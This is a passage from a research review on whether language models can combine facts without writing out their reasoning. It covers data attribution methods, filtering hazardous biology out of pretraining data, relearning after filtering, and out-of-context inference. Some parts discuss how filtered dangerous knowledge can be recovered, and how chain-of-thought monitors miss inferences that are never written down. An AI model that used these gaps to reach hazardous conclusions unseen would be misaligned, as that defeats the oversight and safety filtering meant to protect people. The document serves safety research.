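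A proper test would compare accuracy at several levels of co-occurrence, in models of several sizes. The invented figures below show why average accuracy is not enough. In half the questions, the head and answer never appear in the same document, and in the other half they appear together in at least 100 documents.

| | Never together | Together in 100 or more documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
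| Small model | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Large model, if exposure is a hard limit | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |
| Large model, if size helps everywhere | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Large model, if exposure hardly matters | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The average rises in all three cases, so only the column for pairs that never appeared together distinguishes the hard limit from the alternatives. In the third row, the gap is 20 percentage points, the same as for the small model, so dependence on co-occurrence seems unchanged. But appearing together multiplies the small model's odds by 6.3 and the large model's by only 2.25, so by that measure dependence seems to fall. Researchers would have to choose their measure before seeing the results.

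The models should train on the same public text, so they differ only in size. A second group of models, all the same size, could train on different amounts of text. The questions in each column should involve equally common names and similar relations.

Asking each one-hop question once is not enough to hold knowledge of single facts fixed, because a model may get a fact right in one wording and wrong in another. *Composition Collapse* (2026) describes a stricter check, which accepts a fact only if the model answers consistently across paraphrases and can also answer each part of the question by itself. Six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters still failed to combine some facts that passed this check, and letting them write out their reasoning reduced those failures by a factor of three to five. The new test could use this check and keep only the questions whose facts pass it for every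 model.

The main obstacle to answering this is that the models with public training data may be too weak. OLMo 7B rarely joined natural facts, and the 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* struggled even when the facts were in the prompt. If every model tested scores near zero on pairs of facts that never appeared together in training, the result could mean that no model can join such pairs, or only that these models were too small. The models that clearly can join facts come from developers who keep their training data private. draganover wants those developers to publish how perplexity relates to ability without a chain of thought. The developers could also search their training data and report scores by the number of documents that contain both facts.

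## Whether an inference can be traced to the documents behind it

A developer who searches all of a model's training data can find every document that mentions both Scarlett Johansson and the United States, but the search won't show whether any of them affected the model's answer about the Olympics. Data attribution is meant to measure that effect. If it worked well on two-hop questions, it could show whether the answer came from a page that links Johansson directly to the United States or from separate pages about her birth and the 1984 Games.

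### Estimating what would happen without a document

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and it takes far too much compute for large models. Even small checks need many runs, because training involves chance and one run proves little. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of 50 training examples. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models each missing a different example, for a total of 2,550 runs.

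Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They work with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a text, so a lower loss means the text is more likely. For a query z′ (a question with its answer) and a training document z, the score is

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z′) is the query's loss gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on the answer rises as that weight increases. ∇L(z) is the same list for the document. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

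Sindlinger and colleagues derive the formula by giving the document a small extra weight ε in a training set of n documents. At the end of training, the gradients should balance:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ) + ε ∇L(z) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the trained weights θ respond:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/n, so it shifts the weights by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z). Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so the score leaves it out.

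With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the document would raise the loss on the answer, so the document supported the answer. A negative score means the opposite. Other papers reverse the sign. Lee and colleagues, for example, give harmful text a positive score.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, with

H = diag(2, 0.5), so H⁻¹ = diag(0.5, 2)

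and the query's gradient is (1, 1).

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plain similarity to the query | 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Score with the inverse Hessian | 1 × 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 2 × 0 = 1 | 1 × 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

Measured by similarity alone, document A matters twice as much as B. Correcting for curvature reverses the ranking. The training loss curves steeply along the first weight, so the rest of the data tightly constrains that weight and removing A barely moves it. The data constrains the second weight less, so removing B moves it further.

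Many methods also scale every gradient to the same length, so a document can't rank first just because its gradient is large. In this example, scaling makes the plain scores equal, at 0.71 each. Splitting the correction evenly between query and document before scaling gives scores of 0.45 for A and 0.89 for B.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, which makes the Hessian invertible. Developers usually stop training before reaching such a minimum, and the loss of a real network is flat or curves downward in some directions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the standard fixes make the formula usable but change what it estimates, so it no longer matches leave-one-out retraining exactly.

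### Approximations that fit a large model

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which nobody can store or invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways around this, all applied to compressed gradients.

Gradient similarity, or GradSim, leaves out the Hessian and uses the plain similarity from the example, after scaling. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which estimates curvature from how gradients vary across the training documents and the queries. TrackStar gives less weight to directions that all the queries share, such as those reflecting the wording of a question template.

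K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its curvature table with two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table has 10¹² entries, while the two smaller tables have two million in total. K-FAC is the most faithful of the three in theory, and Ruis and colleagues used a refined version called EK-FAC.

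The usual baseline is BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it can find text that looks relevant but can't determine whether that text affected the model.

How a method is implemented can matter as much as which method is chosen. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC on a small set of queries. Two ranked sentences almost identically, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The third simplifies the query gradients so that many fit in memory at once, as Ruis and colleagues also did. Its rankings correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75.

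### A test with known answers

According to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier studies of influence functions on pretraining data did not explicitly verify that the top-ranked text had the properties behind a model's output. In November 2026, they published a test that checks this. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and divided a corpus into text with the property and text without it. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another only on the text without the property. Then they kept the test items that only the full model got right, since the removed text presumably caused the difference. A good attribution method should rank that text highly for those items.

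They repeated this with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, scoring a sample of five million sentences each time. Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one. For each training sentence, they subtracted its score for the incorrect version from its score for the correct one, which removes influence unrelated to the property.

The table gives results for the largest grammar models and the two models tested on facts. The last column is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best of the three influence methods.

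| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
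| Facts, mixed public text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, presumably because they contain words such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else. It did poorly on facts partly because the ranking subtracted the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for the correct one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" share the word "Paris", so the subtraction left only the country to search for. Ranking by the correct sentence alone improved BM25's results substantially.

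The figures for facts are well above chance, because very few of the five million sentences mention both names in a fact. But they are based on just 52 facts for the mixed corpus and 261 for Wikipedia, and all the models come from a single random seed.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Among the top ten sentences K-FAC found for Wikipedia facts, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling gives too much weight to a single name in a very short sentence. Others expressed the right relation but between different entities.

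It is hard to tell how many of these are errors. A sentence that mentions only Paris can still make "Paris" a more likely answer in general. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a concurrent study of grammar, in which removing influential sentences that the filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. So at least some indirect evidence does affect accuracy.

### Text that states a fact and text that changes a model

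Chang and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. For 5,415 facts, they checked whether each method's ten top-ranked passages included one that stated the fact. BM25 found one for 84.5% of the facts and TrackStar for 51.5%.

They then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact.

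Text that states a fact is therefore not always the text that changes the model most. One reason may be that models learn common facts early, so further statements of those facts change them little. But the test favours TrackStar, which ranks passages by their gradients at the end of training and so roughly predicts the effect of one more training step. The test also measures how adding a passage changes a finished model, not how the model would differ if the passage had been left out of training. With larger models and longer training, the passages TrackStar ranked highly stated the fact more often.

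Ruis and colleagues found the answers to factual questions among the 500 most influential passages only 30% to 55% of the time. The choice of questions may help explain this, since each model got half of its questions wrong and the larger model's questions concerned more obscure facts.

BM25 doesn't always outperform gradient-based methods. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) searched a pool of 5,473 examples for those that stated 66 particular facts. Three gradient-based methods found 47% to 50% of them in their top 50 results, and BM25 found 35%. But a small pool may make gradient methods look better than they are. Chang and colleagues tested an older gradient method, TRAK, using a ranking score that equals 1 when a supporting sentence always comes first. TRAK scored 0.401 when each fact had 300 distracting sentences, and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

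### Why composed answers are harder to trace

Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties that individual examples should carry by themselves, not ones that emerge from interactions between examples. A two-hop inference involves such an interaction, because each hop can depend on different documents.

Keyword search is difficult here because the question doesn't name the bridge. A search for Johansson, the Summer Olympics and the United States has no basis for ranking pages about the 1984 Games above pages about those of 1904, 1932 or 1996. Gradients could in principle identify the right pages, and an example from Chang and colleagues looks like half of such a trace. For a question about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, TrackStar's top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. To answer "Dutch", the model also had to connect Amsterdam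 with the language, which it could have learned from a great many documents.

Any method that removes one document at a time has trouble with facts that many documents repeat. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) points out that if a training set contains two copies of an example, removing one may change nothing even when removing both changes a great deal. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves more generally that if examples fall into groups of interchangeable members, and every group has at least two members, leave-one-out removal gives every example a value of zero. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that removing an example takes away only the information unique to it, because other examples still supply the rest.

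Dividing credit among pages gives stranger results when an inference combines facts from different pages. Suppose a model can answer the Johansson question if its training data includes at least one page with her birth year and one on who hosted the 1984 Games. If there is one page of each kind, the model can't answer without both, so each page gets a score of 1 and the scores for a single inference add up to 2. If there is one birth page and three Olympic pages, the birth page gets 1 and each Olympic page gets 0, even though the model needs at least one of them.

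The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides credit among documents so that the shares add up to the total. It is calculated by adding the documents in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes when it is added. With one birth page and three Olympic pages, the birth page completes the inference unless it comes first, so its value is 3/4. The Olympic pages split the remaining 1/4 equally, getting 1/12 each. With 1,000 Olympic pages, the birth page gets 0.999 and each of the others gets about a millionth. Even a fair division gives nearly all the credit to the rarer fact, so someone who read only the top-ranked documents might never see a page about the Olympics. If the model also learned a general procedure for combining facts, as the third view holds, thousands of pages about other people and events should also get a share.

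Influence functions don't reproduce leave-one-out results exactly, so a repeated document can still get a positive score. But the standard score for a group of documents is the sum of its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that summing overstates the effect of adding near-duplicates and understates the effect of removing them. Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of documents that measures how the two documents' effects on the query combine. In tests on small classifiers, the corrected scores matched the results of retraining much better. Such a term could in principle also capture an inference that needs two different facts, but they did not test that.

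Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured the effect of repetition by teaching a 4-billion-parameter model 50 invented functions, each of which always returns the same value, and varying how many documents described each function. When one document described a function, TRAK ranked it first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents did, fewer than 10% of them appeared in TRAK's top 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% on the same measures. Guessing would have scored 2% throughout. BM25 did well because each function had a distinctive name.

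Part of the problem lies in the loss. If a model gives probability p to the next token, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

The last term is the gradient of the negative log-odds, another way to score the same prediction. The gradient of the usual loss is half as large at p = 0.5 and only 1% as large at p = 0.99. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to a document's score, and the less predictable words around them dominate it. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting, plain gradient similarity found 1% of the supporting documents, and these changes raised that to 100%.

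The researchers removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy on an existing benchmark of real facts. The drop in accuracy grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. The weak results on facts in other studies may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of loss.

Before these changes, no gradient method found more than 32% of the supporting documents for a second task, in which the model applied invented sorting rules to objects with several attributes. Even in this task, each rule could be learned entirely from its own set of documents. Yu and colleagues leave to future work multi-step reasoning, where the supporting documents are spread across several concepts.

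The synthetic people in Karmim and colleagues' work would suit such a test. When their model correctly gives the birthplace of Marcus Halloway's friend, it may be recalling a composed statement or combining facts from two biographies. A reliable attribution method should rank the composed statement highest in the first case and the two biographies highest in the second. Because the models are small, researchers could confirm the result by retraining them without each kind of text.

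### Searching for exact text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in an OLMo model's output that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents that contain them. It matches text directly, so it needs no gradients or assumptions about how training works.

An exact-text match between a model's output and a training document does not show that the model used the document. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the data that shaped a model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support its output. Exact-text search can provide only corroborative attribution.

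Searching for exact wording is particularly limited for latent inferences. If a model answers "the United States", that phrase appears in millions of documents. If it writes out the whole claim, that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Johansson was born, the search may find no match because the premises are worded differently. A failed search for the claim is some evidence against simple copying, but to check for a shortcut, a researcher would still need to search for documents that mention both Johansson and the United States in any wording.

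### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, but a document affects the model at the moment it appears in training, and everything that follows can strengthen or erase that effect. Trajectory-based methods try to follow it. For plain gradient descent, the estimated effect of leaving document z out of training step s is

effect ≈ η ∇L(query, θ_T)ᵀ × [∏ (I − ηₜHₜ)] × ∇L(z, θ_s)

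Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, θ_s and θ_T are the weights at step s and at the end of training, and I is the identity matrix. The product runs over all the steps in between. In a model with one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the effect by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. After ten steps, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the effect remains.

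Most developers use AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the update to each weight separately. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the calculation for AdamW and compared its scores with the results of retraining. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.37 to 0.73 in one setting with GPT-2, and from 0.20 to 0.34 in another with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The estimates were better at low learning rates and for documents near the end of training, where errors had fewer steps to build up.

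Over a full training run, the errors can overwhelm the results. Lee and colleagues applied a trajectory-based method called MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter version of their arithmetic model. The numbers in the calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step they traced backwards. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³. A 32-bit floating-point number can only hold values up to about 10³⁸, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the numbers prevented the overflow, but the scores then predicted the results of retraining little better than chance, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.22.

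Short stretches of training worked much better, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 over 100 steps for the larger model, which has 152 million parameters. But the rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer and scored the same blocks of text again, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.09 at most.

The pattern across types of text was stable. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the corpus, and just as often among the most harmful 5%. It may therefore be possible to identify the kind of text that taught the model to combine two operations, even though the answer for individual worked examples changes from run to run. If latent inference over facts behaves the same way, attribution is more likely to identify a useful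 type of document than the particular pages behind an answer. A page that is the only source of a fact could be an exception, because no other page can take its place.

Matlin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the arithmetic study, argue from results like these that researchers should judge attribution by the pretraining decisions it improves. A ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, but a property that explains the ranking can help researchers choose new data. They propose comparing data chosen by such properties with data chosen by simpler methods, such as quality classifiers, using the same total resources for each, including the computing used for attribution. They say their position would be wrong if the simpler methods did as well.

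One of their examples shows why identifying a property of the training data can be more useful than ranking documents. Earlier researchers used influence functions to find the documents behind a small model's toxic output. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Harmless documents that contained common function words or a few unusual tokens had ranked highly alongside toxic passages. When the researchers instead penalized dense clusters of toxic tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

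This standard suits developers who are choosing data for the next model, but it doesn't answer every question about an existing one. Matlin and colleagues distinguish data that helped form an ability from data that would be useful now, since a model may have already learned all it can from the documents that contributed most to the ability. A researcher who wants to know where a model got the premises of a dangerous conclusion is looking for the first kind of data, and better pretraining decisions would be only indirect evidence that attribution had identified the right documents.

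## Whether removing documents removes the inference

Nadkarni and colleagues retrained a model without the documents that mention both names in a fact. Developers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model have to remove whole subjects, and they need to know whether the model can still infer the missing information from the remaining text.

### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. The first stage of their filter searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on the subject. It flags documents that contain two or more of the terms, about 8% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates whether each flagged document is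 about the subject. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document. The full two-stage filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The first stage is a kind of co-occurrence rule, since it flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. It therefore removes much of the text about a subject, not just statements of particular facts.

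The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they made two harder versions. One drops the questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. In the other, called cloze, the model scores each answer separately and can't compare the options. Random guessing would score 25% on both. The last column of the table averages four general benchmarks.

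| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion tokens | Multiple choice | Cloze | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

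On the cloze version, filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance, with little or no loss of general ability. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. They may still have known some of the facts, or used clues in the answer options. The cloze results support the second explanation. So does another experiment, in which the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject and the scores often rose instead of falling. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test.

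Anthropic got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful documents and found no significant loss on harmless tests. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they measure it against guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

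The filtered model kept two-thirds of its lead, about the same as the weakest multiple-choice result in the table. Chen and colleagues report no cloze test, so it is unclear how much of the remaining lead came from knowledge.

Their work also shows that choosing which documents to remove is hard. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second check, probably because real web pages differ from the test documents. They suggest using influence functions to choose documents instead.

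### Relearning and looking things up

If a filtered model still held the removed knowledge in hidden form, a little further training should bring it back, as it does when developers try to suppress knowledge after pretraining. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. This suggests that most of the knowledge was absent. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that safe data can still support the removed task, and that relearning may be slow for reasons other than missing information.

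Filtering documents out of the training data removes premises from a model's memory, but the model can still reason from them when they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of research papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The model that Cohen and colleagues trained on anonymized names behaved the same way.

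Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering would help even if a capable model could look up or relearn what it lacks, because the model would have to reason about the subject at length in its chain of thought, giving a monitor more to read. This may not hold for short inferences. Detkov and colleagues' results show that models combine facts without writing anything most easily when those facts are in the prompt.

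### Replications and failures

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the strength of a filter by how little compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

Removing medical documents gave the largest model a roughly 30-fold slowdown. Removing medical tokens, even from documents about other things, gave it a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The two filters differed much less on two medical exams, because models trained with either one scored near chance.

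The gap between 30 and 7,000 suggests that models learn a good deal of medicine from short passages in documents that a classifier would not label medical. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 had earlier learned basic French from scraps of French in English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such pages or discard everything else in them. They also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter misses.

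In *DETER*, a replication from November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus and trained models of up to a billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. This result is less worrying than it first looks, because O'Brien and colleagues measured a different kind of recovery. A model can predict medical prose better by picking up its vocabulary and style, which takes little text, whereas answering WMDP-Bio questions requires particular facts, which the model has to learn from text that states them.

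Glarou and Jaggi then changed pretraining so that after every 50 ordinary updates, one update lowered the probability of the removed documents. The largest model now needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as before. It was also worse at medical questions before any further training, so with filtering alone, the model may have learned some medicine from the retained text. But lowering the probability of medical documents could also damage what a model needs to learn medicine later, so these results don't cleanly measure how much the filter missed.

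OpenAI saw little effect in a much more capable model. It had reduced the share of biology data in the pretraining of gpt-oss, an open model, but not in that of o4-mini, which was similar in general ability. It therefore expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the biology scores of gpt-oss were in line with its other abilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered, which makes such results hard to compare.

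Broad filters tend to work better than narrow ones. Casper and colleagues find that the effects of filtering last when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion about broad fields and narrower behaviours. For specialized biology models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that further training and probing may recover abilities despite filtering. Narrow filters may work less well because they leave in neighbouring material from which a model can infer part of the missing topic.

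### A city that no document names

Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter approves. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, had already shown something similar with harmless facts. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements that each gave the distance or direction between a place labelled, for example, "City 50337" and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. "City 50337" stood for Paris, but no document mentioned the two together.

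If the place is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it lies somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second circle, such as one around Santiago, crosses the first at two points, and a third usually identifies the correct one. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances so that the model could not match a statement to an exact distance it remembered. The model saw 5,045 statements about each place, based on about 500 known cities and several phrasings.

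When asked directly which city the label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average without a chain of thought. They could also use the answer to identify a dish people commonly eat there, giving the right dish a probability of 57% when the four other options came from nearby countries.

Four other tasks varied the kind of evidence.

| Task | What one document shows | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
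|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | Whether it lands on one side 70% or 80% of the time | Preferred 80% in both cases |
| Functions | One input and its output | The rule, such as x + 14 | Defined most simple rules but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no name for the rule | Which two rules produced the data | Poor, but above the baseline |
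| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones is odd | The value of each | Gave the right values 80% probability |

The coin result is less of a failure than it looks, because the models' weights held information that their answers didn't reflect. Models trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly than the others did, and the researchers could use the strength of the preference to tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases.

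In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for conclusions that require reasoning not written in the prompt or the reply. The reasoning can happen while the model answers or while it trains. In these tasks it probably happened during training. The model had already learned where Paris is, and a change to its weights that made it treat "City 50337" like "Paris" would improve its predictions on thousands of statements at once.

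GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when the statements were in its prompt than when it was trained on them. With up to 200 statements and no chain of thought, it essentially failed at the cities, coins and parity tasks. This is evidence against the explanation that the trained model memorized the statements and worked out the city when asked, since it should then have been able to do the same with the statements in its prompt. Two-hop questions show the reverse pattern, perhaps because they need only two facts, while these tasks require the model to combine many weak clues, which training does gradually.

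Once a model has learned the hidden fact through training, that fact is much like any other stored fact, and combining it with another is still hard. On questions that required chaining two of the hidden functions, models beat the baseline by only 6%, even though they had trained on similar questions about other functions.

### More capable models

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of the four, it was no better at the training task, so the gain didn't come just from fitting the data more closely. However, the two models may differ in more than size, and the researchers don't treat the comparison as conclusive. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous, which would need much more complex reasoning.

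Later work has found that a model can infer something as broad as a historical period. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A filter would have no obvious reason to remove a list of old bird names.

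Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doesn't show how quickly the ability grows. Current models are much better than GPT-4 at other kinds of reasoning without writing out the steps, so failure rates from 2024 are probably a poor guide to what these models can infer.

### What the counts can't show

No document mentions both "City 50337" and Paris. In a two-hop test, this would be reassuring because it makes a learned shortcut less likely. Here, the model will learn the connection anyway, so counting the documents that mention both does not help predict it.

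Counting the other pairs doesn't help either, because no count of names can show whether the corpus identifies the city. If the distances were shuffled, so that the figure for Sydney appeared with Nairobi and the figure for Nairobi with Lima, every pair of names would appear together exactly as often as before, but the statements would no longer point to Paris or any other city.

The frequency of the answer by itself seems to matter. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even after Treutlein and colleagues added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could tell Paris from London, and both pairs of cities are about 350 kilometres apart, so distance doesn't explain the difference. Paris and London are both famous, whereas Istanbul is much better known abroad than Ankara, and the model's bias toward Istanbul outweighed the evidence. The researchers therefore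 used only well-known cities, so the 56% describes favourable cases. This suggests that a model is most likely to infer a hidden fact from scattered clues when the answer appears often in its training data.

That also helps reconcile the two sets of results. Paris appeared thousands of times in GPT-3.5's pretraining data, and fine-tuning only had to attach a new label to it. O'Brien and colleagues removed the subject, including the vocabulary and background a model would need to recognize an answer. The evidence was also far more concentrated in the city experiment, where every document gave information about one of five hidden places. If each were 50 tokens long, all 25,225 documents together would equal about 0.0002% of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used.

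The cloze scores suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model could not reconstruct specific facts from the roughly 90% of documents that remained. But WMDP-Bio mostly tests facts that someone has written down. It does not test whether a model can combine premises left by a filter to reach a conclusion that no document states, so a good result on the benchmark does not show that the filter prevents this kind of inference.

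### How much scattered evidence is enough

Treutlein and colleagues did not try to find the smallest number of documents that would work. They did calculate how many coin flips an ideal reader would need to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence. The dividing line is 75%, which is 5 points from either value. The share of heads in n flips typically varies by about 0.433/√n, and 90% confidence requires the 5 points to cover 1.28 times that:

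n ≈ (1.28 × 0.433 / 0.05)² ≈ 123

Their own figure is 122 flips. No model could do reliably better with fewer, so the useful measurement is how many times that number a real model needs.

Researchers could test this by hiding harmless invented facts in ordinary pretraining text, for example the location of a research station known only by a code name. They would spread clues, such as flight times, sunset times and distances, over different kinds of document, then train separate models on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 clues. They should also put the same clues in a corpus ten times as large, to show whether the number of clues or their share of the text matters. They should place some stations near famous cities and others near obscure ones, and use models of several sizes.

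A comparison corpus would contain the same documents with the figures shuffled. If models name the right place only when the figures are consistent, they have inferred it, and a difference in co-occurrence can't explain the result. Another corpus would include a few documents that state the location outright. If 1,000 clues raised accuracy as much as three plain statements, developers would know roughly how much information remains after a filter removes the statements but keeps the clues.

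The most important result would be how the number of clues a model needs for each fact changes with model size. If even the largest models need thousands, scattered evidence matters mainly for subjects that many documents touch on. If the number falls towards what the ideal reader needs as models grow, the same corpus may be safe for one model but not for a larger one.

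## Whether corpus analysis can forecast dangerous latent inferences

A forecast of a latent inference would give the probability, before anyone tests the model, that the model can reach a particular conclusion without writing the steps. Developers have the documents before training starts, so if forecasts based on them were accurate, developers could change the training data before paying for the training.

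A forecast also has to specify the model and the test conditions, or nobody can check it. Even adding filler tokens to the prompt can change how many two-hop questions a model gets right.

No published study appears to have used corpus analysis to forecast dangerous inferences and then scored the forecasts. But evidence on several parts of the problem is enough to rule out some simple methods.

### Two kinds of dangerous inference

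A model might combine hazardous technical knowledge from separate documents. For example, one paper might describe how a compound behaves, and another might explain why that behaviour would matter in a weapon. A malicious user could use the conclusion even if the model didn't write out the steps, but a developer's monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss the unwritten inference.

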